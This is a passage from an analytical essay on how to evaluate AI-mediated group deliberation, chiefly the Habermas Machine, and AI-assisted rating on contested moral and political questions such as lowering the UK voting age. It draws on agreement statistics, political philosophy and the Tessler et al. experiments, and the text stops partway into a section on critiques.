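# Evaluating AI-mediated deliberation and AI-aided rating on contested value questions

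## What is being evaluated, and why there is no answer key

AI systems now take part in human judgements about politics and morals. In AI-mediated deliberation, a group discusses an issue while an AI system passes on, summarises, moderates or combines what its members say. In AI-aided rating, a person judges something, such as a chatbot's answer, after seeing evidence, arguments or a suggested score from an AI. On a contested value question, informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, so there is no answer that all of them accept as correct. Researchers therefore can't test whether the AI helped by comparing the result with a correct answer, as they normally would.

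### A joint statement and a rating

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that collects people's views and drafts text for the group to accept or amend. Small groups of UK adults, typically five people, used it to work on contested questions. The full set had about 5,500 questions, including whether the United Kingdom should lower its voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes writing a private paragraph, usually a position with a reason. From these paragraphs the AI drafts several candidate group statements, short texts meant to express what the group can jointly accept. The participants rate and rank the candidates, write criticisms of the winner, and then rate and rank a revised batch. A round takes about 15 minutes.

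The deliberation ends with a paragraph about the voting age that five people endorse to varying degrees. It is harder to establish whether the paragraph is good. All five might endorse it because it captures something they share, or because it is too vague for anyone to object to. An evaluator who favours votes at 16 should not mark the paragraph down for opposing the idea.

The rating case is less visible to the public. Chatbot developers ask people to compare their models' answers. Suppose a user once promised an elderly father never to put him in a care home. The father now has dementia, the user is worn out, and the user asks a chatbot whether breaking the promise would be wrong. One answer is that the promise no longer binds, because neither of them foresaw the illness. The other is that it still binds, and it includes advice on finding help at home. A rater has to pick the better answer,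 and an AI assistant shows an argument for each. The rater leans towards the second answer at first, but picks the first after reading the arguments. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave some of their raters this kind of two-sided help, but for checking facts.

Both kinds of judgement have consequences outside the experiment. France, Canada and Iceland have made important national decisions using citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public deliberate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) opens with the American system for allocating donor kidneys. After complaints in the early 2000s that the rules were unfair, patients, experts and advocates argued over the trade-offs through many rounds of consultation, and took 20 years to arrive at a formula that weighs ten variables. An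 AI that shortened this process would be valuable, provided the formula still came from the participants' own reasons.

Developers, meanwhile, use ratings to train models. They gather many choices of the form "this answer is better than that one" and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Jain and colleagues point out that it depends on people judging accurately. If an assistant nudged most raters towards the first answer about the father's promise, the next chatbot would be more likely to tell its users that such promises lapse. Developers also use human ratings to test their models, so the tests could miss this bias.

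### Facts and values in the same question

Much of the argument over the voting age is about facts that researchers can check. One is whether people who get the vote at 16 use it. Research quoted on SPICe Spotlight (2026), the Scottish Parliament's research blog, found that they tend to vote in greater numbers than people who first get the chance at 18 or later, and that in Austria and Scotland this higher turnout can persist. Another is whether they could swing a general election. The House of Lords Library counted 120 constituencies in 2024, about 18% of seats, where the number of 16- and 17-year-olds was larger than the winning margin. That is an upper limit on the seats they could swing, since some would not vote and the rest would not all vote the same way.

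No count settles whether 16-year-olds *ought* to have the vote. In *Votes at 16* (2026), the UK Government's policy paper for a bill that would lower the voting age, ministers defend the change as "only right and fair". They also predict that voting early will lay the foundations for lifelong participation. A long enough study of turnout could confirm or refute that prediction, but not the claim that the change is fair.

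People rarely separate factual claims from value judgments when they argue. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* reports that, when the House of Lords debated the bill, the Conservative Lord Udny-Lister accused the Labour government of "gerrymandering", meaning that it was reshaping the electorate for its own advantage. That charge rests partly on a forecast of how teenagers will vote. Baroness Coffey shared the suspicion but undercut the forecast by mentioning polls that put Reform and the Greens at least level with Labour. Lord Udny-Lister also argued that so large a constitutional change needs a referendum, a claim that no poll can test. Lord Murphy replied for Labour that interest in politics had risen enormously in Scotland and Wales since they lowered the voting age, which somebody could check, and that a manifesto commitment is as good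 as a referendum, which is a view about what makes a decision legitimate.

Amendments to the House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) included one to keep the voting age at 18, one to set it at 17 and one to require a referendum. Stanford (2026) observes in *The Government's Electoral Reform Proposals* that the debate has generally focused on what else people may legally do at a given age. We can look up what the law permits at each age, but not whether those permissions have anything to do with voting.

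Some claims that look factual are only partly factual, such as "Sixteen-year-olds are mature enough to vote." A psychologist could measure maturity, but people disagree about how much maturity is enough to vote.

An evaluator can still mark the factual part of a group statement or a chatbot's answer for accuracy. A statement that got Austrian turnout wrong would be a worse statement for people on every side. But an AI could present only true facts and still favour one side by choosing which ones to include.

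### Where gold labels run out

Evaluators usually score ratings against gold labels, which are ratings they treat as correct. Jain and colleagues had 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, each labeled "Accurate" or "Inaccurate" by high-quality human raters. They measured the accuracy of other ratings of the same sentences as the share that matched these labels.

Evaluators can use that fraction to compare people with AI raters (AI systems that give the rating themselves), and to compare people working alone with people who have help. It also lets them tell whether the AI talked a rater out of a mistake or into one. In the case of the father's promise, the rater moved from the second answer to the first. An evaluator with a gold label could look up whether that was an improvement, but without one, the evaluator knows only that the rater switched.

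Jain and colleagues concede that there might already be domains where nobody has a good way of getting golden labels, and their example is moral reasoning. They mention this in passing near the end of a paper about fact-checking and don't argue for it, but the difficulty is easy to reproduce.

Suppose an evaluator decides which answer is correct by majority vote. A hundred raters judge the two answers unaided, and 60 prefer the first, so the evaluator labels it correct and scores the panel at 60% accuracy. Now every rater gets an assistant so persuasive that all 100 choose the first answer. Measured accuracy rises to 100%, but only because 40 people dropped a view they may have had good reasons for. Having experts set the label doesn't solve the problem, because moral philosophers disagree too, and somebody has to choose which philosophers to ask.

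Evaluators have no answer key for contested value questions because no existing method of finding the right answer would be acceptable to people on both sides. This is true even if moral questions do have right answers, as many philosophers think.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has placed this difficulty within a wider account of human supervision. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement is critical at every stage of training an AI system to behave as people want, from curating the data to auditing the system and overseeing its work. They name five bottlenecks:

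- judgements that are biased or that shift with the context
- values that are plural and contested
- the small amount of material that people can attend to and get through
- difficulty in thinking through what would have happened otherwise
- work that the rater doesn't know enough to check

Plural and contested values differ from the other four items on this list, which more time, better tools or more knowledge should ease. Two raters with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of dementia care could still disagree about the father's promise.

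Much of the research on helping raters excludes this case by assumption. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, does so openly, to its credit. Its section on systematic human error assumes that an AI's output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it straight away. That is reasonable for computer code, which either works or doesn't, but in the case of the promise the assumption is itself in dispute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes a neighbouring problem, "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is about AI safety research, where a later disaster could at least show that the judges had been wrong.

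Some ratings on moral questions are still open to criticism. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes human values as latent (not directly observable), dependent on context, different across people and cultures, and changing over time. It also lists ordinary distortions in ratings, such as anchoring, in which a first number or suggestion influences the judgement that follows. Bridgers, a co-author of the fact-checking study, similarly says that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, yet a person can be wrong about their own values and about what those values imply for a decision. So when two raters disagree about the promise, some of the gap may come from their values and some from tiredness or from whichever answer they read first. Without an answer key, an evaluator has no quick way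 to tell how much each contributes.

### Scales, control groups and Krippendorff's alpha

Evaluators can still record what people report and compare the reports, most often using a rating scale. In their 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement, or how strongly a person agrees with a statement, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree". They separately asked participants to rate the quality of the argument regardless of their own opinion, which is sensible, since people can find a statement well argued and still reject it.

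Averaging answers on a scale from 1 to 7 can hide how divided a group is on a contested question. A group in which everyone is neutral has an average of 4, and so does a group in which half the members answer 1 and half answer 7. Averaging also treats all steps on the scale as equal, but the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

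A control group does the same task without the AI, or without the part of it being tested. Jain and colleagues had raters who worked unaided, and Tessler and colleagues had participants who exchanged opinions directly, with no mediator. The unaided raters in the fact-checking study scored 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Comparing unaided ratings from the first wave with AI-aided ratings from the later one could therefore have credited the AI with gains that came from practice. Running the control group at the same time avoids this error. The comparison then measures how much the AI changed people's answers, but not whether it improved them.

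The last tool measures inter-rater agreement, which is how far raters agree beyond what chance would give. Raw percentages are misleading here. Artstein gives the example of a text of 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 belong to the rare category annotators are looking for. If two annotators each mark 200 with no overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. The formula, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets it out, is

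α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters on the same items and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For Artstein's two annotators alpha comes out at about −0.01.

In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories, 0 and 1. A 1 could mean "the first answer is better". Meg gives a 1 to items 2 and 9 and a 0 to the other eight. Owen gives a 1 to items 1, 2, 3 and 6 and a 0 to the other six.

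Meg and Owen differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so Dₒ = 4/10 = 0.4. Their 20 ratings comprise 14 zeros and 6 ones. Dₑ is the chance that two of these ratings, drawn at random, differ, which is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 ≈ 0.095, so their agreement on six of the ten items is barely better than chance.

On scales with more than two steps, alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. If the evaluator treats the steps as evenly spaced, alpha weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 7 counts 36 times as much as a 6 against a 7. An alpha reported without its scale type is hard to interpret, because the same ratings can produce different values. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when the values are treated as names, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

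The larger problem on contested value questions is that a low alpha can reflect consistent moral disagreement. Krippendorff designed the measure to show how far data can be trusted to represent the things that people rated, so a low value would normally be a warning about the data. But suppose Meg and Owen hold opposite moral views and apply them with complete consistency to ten pairs of answers, so that they differ on every pair, and each picks the first answer five times. Observed disagreement (Dₒ) is then 1, the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ) is 0.526, and alpha is −0.9, which is lower than the score of around 0 expected from two people flipping coins. An assistant that persuaded Owen to make all ten of Meg's choices would raise alpha to 1, whether or not its arguments were any good.

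## What can stand in for a correct answer

Without an answer key, evaluators have to score something else. There are five main candidates:

- whether the people affected accept the result
- whether it represents their views fairly
- whether it came from a sound process
- whether it resembles what a trusted human procedure would have given
- whether it stays the same when irrelevant features change, such as the wording or the order of the options

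An AI system can do well on any one of these stand-ins for a correct answer and still give a bad result. Political philosophers worked on most of them long before anyone applied them to AI, because democracies also have to make decisions without agreeing on the right answer. A parliament, for example, has to set a voting age even if its members disagree about what it should be.

### Acceptance by the people affected

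The most demanding version of this standard comes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher after whom the Habermas Machine is named. Habermas (1998) writes in *Communicative Ethics* that a norm is valid only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". Practical discourse is a discussion in which people try to convince one another about what they ought to do. Everyone concerned would have to accept how the norm, if everybody followed it, would foreseeably affect each person's interests and values.

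Habermas sets four conditions for such a discussion. It must exclude nobody who could make a relevant contribution, and it must give everyone an equal chance to speak. The participants must mean what they say, and they must be free from pressure, so that they say yes or no only because of the better reasons.

Acceptance in this sense is different from a bargain. If a supporter of votes at 16 agrees to leave the voting age at 18 in return for a new youth centre, the two sides have made a deal without either convincing the other.

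An endorsement score doesn't distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who merely settled, since either could give a 6 out of 7. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) warn in *Position* that users may prefer agreement to productive disagreement, and simplification to nuance. If so, a tool could raise its satisfaction scores by making the discussion worse.

An evaluator may also measure acceptance among the wrong people. Tessler and colleagues asked adults the voting-age question, so the 16-year-olds it concerns most had no say. In the care-home case, the rater accepts or rejects an answer about a promise to someone else's father.

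Taken literally, the standard also gives everyone a veto, including people with appalling views. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, responds by counting only objections from "qualified" points of view. Someone who believes that their race has a right to rule others can't defeat a political justification by rejecting it. This restriction is sensible, but Estlund deliberately leaves open which views are disqualifying. An evaluator would have to decide, and could easily be tempted to disqualify anyone who gave the statement a 1.

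### Fair representation of views

A statement can give each view the weight it deserves even if nobody much likes the result. To score a statement on this, an evaluator has to know which views the group holds and how much weight each deserves.

Weighting the ratings is difficult because two rules that can each be defended as fair may favor different statements. Suppose five people rate two statements on the seven-point scale. Statement A gets four 7s and a 1, and statement B gets five 5s. A has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but B is better for the least satisfied person, who gives it a 5 and gives A a 1.

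Palomo Hernández notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation* that the designers of the Habermas Machine faced this choice with a 2022 predecessor. They chose the average, and reported that maximising the expected agreement of the most dissenting member gave similar results. That is reassuring about the groups they studied, but the example above shows that the two rules can give different results. The later system combines predicted rankings instead. In the example, four of the five people rank A first, so A would win however strongly the fifth person dislikes it.

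A result can also faithfully represent a flawed group. Palomo Hernández takes up the sociologist Zajko's point that a system can accurately match an "unequal ground truth" and so reproduce the inequality. Suppose none of the 100 raters on a panel judging the father's promise has ever cared for a parent with dementia. An AI rater that reproduces the panel's 60–40 split represents the panel accurately but leaves out the people who know most about the situation. Even a formal guarantee of representation covers only the people whose views were included.

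If three of the five people change their minds during the discussion, an accurate summary of their opening paragraphs will misrepresent what they now think.

### A sound process

Perhaps the evaluator should ignore the result and inspect how the group reached it. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of procedure the group used. Rawls (1999) distinguishes three kinds in *A Theory of Justice*.

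An example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake by having one person cut it and take the last piece. We know beforehand that equal slices are fair, and the cutter has every reason to make them equal. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime, but no set of rules guarantees it. Pure procedural justice has no test of the result apart from whether the procedure was followed. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets. If everyone joins voluntarily and nobody cheats, whatever each person ends up with is fair.

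Checking facts against gold labels is like a trial, where there is a correct answer independent of the procedure. Contested value questions look more like fair bets, where any outcome is fair because the procedure was, but that resemblance doesn't establish that every outcome of a fair AI-mediated process is fair.

Rawls holds that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if the group actually carries it out. Almost any distribution of money *could* have come from a series of fair bets, so that possibility doesn't justify a distribution. The Habermas Machine uses a model to predict how each participant would rank the candidate statements, then holds an election with the predicted rankings. On Rawls's account, this simulated election can't make its winner fair. Participants afterwards rank the surviving statements themselves, and that vote can make its winner fair, but only as a choice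 among those statements.

The prediction step has a right answer, which is how the person would actually have ranked the statements. An evaluator can find out that ranking by asking them. If the predictions were less accurate for people who write less fluently, those people would lose influence before the real vote began.

Fairness is also too easy to achieve. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, points out that nothing is fairer than tossing a coin between two options, yet we would not accept a coin toss as a way to make law. Adding discussion doesn't fix this, because a group could deliberate for a week and then draw at random from every option that still had a supporter, and the draw would be just as fair as a vote. Praising the process for responding to good reasons doesn't help either, because calling some reasons better than others already requires a standard that doesn't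 come from the process.

Estlund concludes that a good procedure must be fair and have some tendency to reach good decisions, a view called epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). His model is a jury trial, where a jailer should not free a prisoner whom the jury has convicted, even if the jury got it wrong. But the verdict binds the jailer only because trials are reasonably good at sorting the guilty from the innocent. If juries decided at random, it is hard to see why the jailer should follow their verdicts.

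Under this standard, a democratic procedure must do better than chance and be the best of those that all qualified points of view can accept, but it need not outperform experts. Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them. By the same reasoning, excellent moral judgement would not by itself entitle an AI rater to settle the question of the father's promise.

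A less ambitious explanation of what is wrong with deciding by coin flip is that, unlike a vote, it doesn't tend to select what most people think best. This explanation doesn't require a standard of good decisions, but an evaluator who relies on it is back to counting who accepts what.

Estlund's view is harder to test, because an evaluator must show that a process does better than chance on questions with no answer key. The comparison with juries is weakest here, since a defendant either committed the crime or didn't. One option is to try the process on uncontested moral questions, such as whether you may break a lunch appointment to take an injured child to hospital. If an AI mediator led groups to say no, that would be good evidence against the process, but a unanimous yes would tell the evaluator little about how the process handles contested questions such as the voting age.

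### Resemblance to a trusted human procedure

Evaluators can also compare the AI's result with the result people reach without it. The benchmark might be a human mediator, a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after a balanced discussion. This comparison assumes that the human procedure is trustworthy and that an AI that gives the same results is too.

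In Estlund's terms, this gives the evaluator an independent standard after all, because a standard only has to be independent of the procedure that actually produced the result. The outcome of a different procedure, even an imaginary one, can therefore serve as the standard. Philosophers have proposed several such procedures, including Habermas's ideal discussion.

Real human procedures have faults, though. Suppose a mediator always lets the most confident speaker have the last word. An AI system scored on how closely it matches that mediator would lose marks for correcting the habit.

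Even a good benchmark can mislead. If a program could read police files and predict jury verdicts correctly 95% of the time, we still would not send people to prison on its predictions, partly because some would be wrong, but also because a defendant is owed an actual hearing. Rawls's condition applies here as well. A forecast of what a citizens' assembly would decide may be useful, but it doesn't involve any actual deliberation by citizens.

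### Consistency when irrelevant features change

Some tests need neither a correct answer nor a human benchmark. In these tests, the evaluator changes something that shouldn't affect the result and checks whether it does.

Suppose 100 raters considering the father's promise see the argument that it has lapsed before the argument that it still binds, and 60 of them decide that it has lapsed. Another 100 raters from the same pool see the arguments in the opposite order, and only 45 decide that it has lapsed. With groups this small, some of the gap could be luck, but if it held up in a larger sample, the order would be influencing the raters' decisions. That would breach Habermas's condition that only reasons should move people, since coming first is not a reason. An evaluator can test an AI mediator the same way by submitting the five paragraphs in a different order, or changing which side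 the question names first, and comparing the resulting statements.

It is hard to decide which features are irrelevant. Palomo Hernández found this question among the examples behind the Habermas Machine's question set: "Would it be a good idea to further increase taxes for corporations?" The word "further" can imply that these taxes have already gone up a lot. If a group answers differently without the word, it may have been manipulated by the wording, or it may have reasonably taken the word as information about current policy.

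Consistency is also compatible with any amount of bias. An assistant that always argues for keeping the promise, whatever the order or phrasing, passes all of these tests. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant has no problem, although failing is strong evidence that it has one.

### Is agreement the wrong target?

Acceptance is the easiest of the five standards to measure, but it attracts the most criticism. Some theorists think a group's agreement is a poor goal.

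The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) takes the most uncompromising position, arguing in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* that antagonism is a permanent part of politics and that a rational consensus which includes everyone is impossible. She thinks Rawls and Habermas neglect the passions and group loyalties that drive political life. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting but accept that the other side's position is legitimate.

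*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes a related worry from Iris Marion Young that appeals to the common good too easily present the interests of powerful people as everyone's interests, and that people with less power then have to set their own concerns aside. An AI mediator that aims for a high endorsement score could cause the same problem, because including one member's awkward complaint may lower the score.

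Knops (2012) replies that Mouffe's position contradicts itself, because she uses rational arguments to defend the universal claim that rational consensus is impossible in principle. Her own model also presupposes agreement on some basic ethical and political principles. This is a fair objection to the claim that consensus is impossible. It does much less to weaken her practical warning that an apparent consensus may hide somebody's defeat, which is the part of her position that an evaluator needs.

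Dryzek and Niemeyer try to keep both ideals by placing them at different levels. People can go on disagreeing about values, beliefs and preferences while agreeing about the terms of the disagreement, which they call meta-consensus. For the voting age it might look like this:

| Subject of disagreement | Simple consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone puts equal say above maturity | Everyone accepts that equal say and maturity are both legitimate concerns |
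| Beliefs | Everyone expects votes at 16 to raise turnout for life | Everyone finds both the hopeful and the doubtful forecast credible |
| Preferences | Everyone wants the voting age to be 16 | Everyone agrees that the choice is between 16, 17 and 18 |

A group could achieve everything in the right-hand column and still split three to two. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) propose meta-consensus as one outcome that real deliberation should produce, and argue that researchers can study it empirically. But meta-consensus isn't automatically good, since a group could agree to treat a reasonable concern as illegitimate. The 2006 article cautions that both the content of a meta-consensus and how people reach it need scrutiny.

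Critics of the Habermas Machine apply similar arguments to the system itself. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that participants who never talk to each other are not deliberating. Sætra adds that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not respect, trust or empathy, so the machine might create only "the illusion of consensus". Tessler and colleagues did survey participants afterwards, and participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints. That answers part of the complaint, though people can learn what their opponents think without coming to trust them.

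Other critics argue that the designers have misread Habermas. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, questions the nature of the agreement that an AI consensus generator would produce. Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*: Habermas does not hold that deliberation should be structured with consensus as its goal. Palomo Hernández makes the same case at greater length. Participants must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position, but a discussion that ends without agreement has not failed. In a 2022 article, Habermas described consensus as "unattainable".

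The critics are right that Habermas does not predict agreement. But agreement matters more in the 1998 text than they suggest, because the validity of a moral norm there depends on whether everyone concerned *could* accept it. Five people's scores after 15 minutes of writing and ranking are weak evidence of what everyone concerned could accept.

Palomo Hernández goes further and argues that the machine makes agreement necessary, because its design does not let a deliberation end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. This seems overstated. The machine will always produce a statement, but participants can answer "strongly disagree", and five such answers would record the failure to agree. If an evaluator measures quality by endorsement, however, a group that discovers a real and lasting disagreement will score badly.

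The system's designers reply that they take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. It therefore need not be a single shared view. A group statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", so that the group would know what to vote on or discuss next.

This is a good answer to the objection that an AI mediator can only manufacture unanimity, but it is a weaker defence of the 2024 experiments. The statements in those experiments were of the "we believe" kind, and the system chose among drafts by predicting how participants would rank them. A draft that described a split could therefore win only if the model predicted that participants would rank it highly.

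### A bland statement that everyone accepts

Suppose five people discuss the voting age. One wants it lowered because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, and another because voting early forms a habit. Two want to keep it at 18, one because of maturity and the other because 18 is when most adult rights begin. The fifth thinks that only a referendum can settle it. The AI mediator offers two drafts:

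- **Bland:** "We believe that young people's voices matter and that any change to the voting age deserves careful thought."
- **Frank:** a paragraph that sets out all five positions with their reasons, and adds that the group agrees on wanting more young people to vote.

Everyone gives the bland draft a 6. The frank draft gets scores from 4 to 6, averaging 5, because each person has to sign a paragraph containing arguments they reject.

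The bland draft scores highest on endorsement. It would probably read the same if the evaluator reordered the opinions, and the vote that chose it was fair. It also resembles what human committees often write. But it contains none of the five people's reasons, so it fails badly on representation. It would also fail Habermas's test of whether people can accept a norm together with its consequences, because it doesn't propose a norm.

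Zaghouani suggests two remedies, in a design that is still a blueprint for testing. Every draft would carry a "tension" line that names the value conflicts the group has not resolved. The system would also choose drafts by a combined score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the draft matches each cluster of opinions in the group, diversity measures how closely it matches the minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. The Greek letters are weights that somebody has to choose.

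The choice of weights can change which draft wins, even when the only criteria are endorsement and coverage, each scored from 0 to 1. The bland draft's endorsement is 0.83 and the frank draft's is 0.67. Suppose their coverage is 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. With equal weights, the frank draft wins by 0.78 to 0.52. If endorsement gets nine-tenths of the weight, the bland draft wins by 0.77 to 0.69.

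Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree beforehand on acceptable ranges for the weights and sign them as a "deliberation constitution". That is better than leaving the choice to a software company. But people who disagree about the voting age may disagree about the weights too, especially once they work out which kind of statement each setting favours.

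## Comparing AI-written group statements with human-written ones

The main evidence on whether an AI mediator writes better group statements than a person comes from experiments on the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues collected the data in 2023, using some UK participants to train the system and others to test it in seven experiments. They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The experiments are unusually thorough, but some of the article's summary claims are stronger than its results support.

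### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The system consists of two language models, both fine-tuned from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. The larger model drafts statements. The smaller one, about a fiftieth of the size, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.

Take five people discussing the voting age, each of whom has written a private paragraph (65 words on average). The larger model reads all five paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller model then reads one person's paragraph alongside one candidate and produces a score, r, for how much that person should like it. Tessler and colleagues trained it on rankings by real participants, which they broke down into pairs and fitted to a Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the chance that a person prefers candidate i to candidate j is

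P(i over j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

Two candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 and the other scores 1, the first has about a 73% chance.

The system sorts the candidate statements by score to predict each person's ranking, then treats the five rankings as votes in which only the order counts. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues argued for ignoring how strongly people feel, because adding up strengths of preference assumes that one person's "strongly" can be compared with another's and rewards anyone who exaggerates.

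The system counts the votes by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates by how many people rank each one above the other. A candidate that beats all the others wins. If there is no such candidate, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of wins. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A finishes above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

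The designers chose the Schulze method partly because near-duplicate drafts can't split the vote. Suppose three of the five people prefer a compromise draft and two prefer a blunt one. The larger model writes three versions of the compromise, and each of its supporters has a different favourite. If only first choices counted, the blunt draft would win with two votes to one for each version of the compromise. Under the Schulze method, every version of the compromise beats the blunt draft three to two.

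The system repeats this process to produce the handful of statements that participants see. Participants then rank these statements, and the system uses the Schulze method to count those rankings too. The larger model writes the revised batch using the participants' criticisms, the original paragraphs and the winning statement. Finally, each participant chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

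The explainer *Habermas Machine* describes a sample session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning initial statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but came down mostly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five ended up against fining people who don't vote, and one still dissented. A human mediator might well have made the same proposal about turnout. But a statement like this adds to the group's views as well as summarizing them, which complicates any measure that compares it with what people originally wrote.

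Tessler and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. Looking back in 2026, they concluded that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. Choosing well among many drafts apparently mattered more than the extra training in writing them.

Tessler and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, to predict participants' rankings without special training. According to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, it did better than chance but significantly worse than the small model trained on people's actual rankings.

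### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of up to six. They randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator, gave that person instructions on writing a good group statement, and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI.

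Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and groups, the AI's figure was 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The AI's advantage is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it isn't large, even though the human writers were untested members of the public writing for a bonus.

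Participants also rated each statement for endorsement and quality. The odds of getting at least a given rating were higher for AI statements than for human ones, with an odds ratio of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the ratings of human statements were "agree" or better, an odds ratio of 1.36 would mean that about 58% of the ratings of AI statements were that good. If half of the human statements' quality ratings were at or above a given level, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that about 61% of the AI statements' ratings were.

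The AI's statements may have done better partly because they were longer. They averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, even though the researchers had revised the task several times to encourage longer human statements. Length affected rankings, endorsement and quality ratings. When Tessler and colleagues controlled for it, the AI still had the advantage on endorsement. They make that claim only for endorsement, so the 56% preference and the higher quality ratings may be partly due to length.

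The mediators also had a disadvantage that had little to do with writing ability. The AI had learned from the reactions of more than 2,000 people, and it chose its statement from 16 drafts by predicting how the group would vote on them. The mediator had some instructions and submitted one statement. If the simulated election was the most useful part of the system, much of the gap might come from choosing among several drafts. An evaluator could test this by having the mediator write several drafts and using the same smaller model to pick one.

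The comparison also had no critique round. A good mediator might use criticisms very well, for instance by noticing that two complaints about the voting age have the same cause. The experiment therefore compared an AI's first statement with an amateur's, and provides little evidence about how either compares with a professional who can go back to the group. Tessler and colleagues describe the human mediators as nonprofessional and play down the idea of "superhuman" mediation. They put more weight on speed, since the AI took seconds and the people took several minutes.

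Participants' beliefs about AI could also have influenced their ratings. Sætra, in Communications of the ACM, asks whether people would judge identical statements differently if they came from a machine rather than a human. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern in a letter to *Science*. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises their concern as being that trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. People who see the AI as neutral may not realise that somebody chose the voting rule.

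A fairly cheap experiment could measure how labeling a statement as human-written or AI-written affects readers' judgments of it. Researchers would take statements written by people and by the AI, and randomly tell readers that each came from a person or a machine. Any difference in how readers judged the same statement under the two labels could not be due to the writing.

### What outside readers thought

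Participants in a deliberation may like a statement because it flatters their side, so Tessler and colleagues asked another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, to rate the statements on nine qualities. They averaged five readers' ratings for each statement.

These readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings of the AI and human statements did not differ significantly on whether the statements fairly summarised the group's opinions, included the minority view or were polarising.

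The article's opening summary describes this as higher ratings for "quality, clarity, informativeness, and perceived fairness". "Fairness" there may mean that the writer's own opinion showed less, which is one part of fairness. Outsiders didn't rate the AI's statements as fairer when asked about a fair summary, but a reader of the article's opening summary would naturally assume that they found those statements fairer to the group.

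Some of the positive results are also uncertain. With nine comparisons, there is a good chance that one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0056. The result for clarity and informativeness passes easily, with a p-value of 0.001. The results for logic, the majority view and the writer's own opinion have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and would not pass. The correction is strict, so those differences may still be real, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

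Outside readers can also give an evaluator only limited information. They can recognise a clear paragraph, but a participant is better placed to know that the mediator left out the one point they cared about.

### Do the critiques help?

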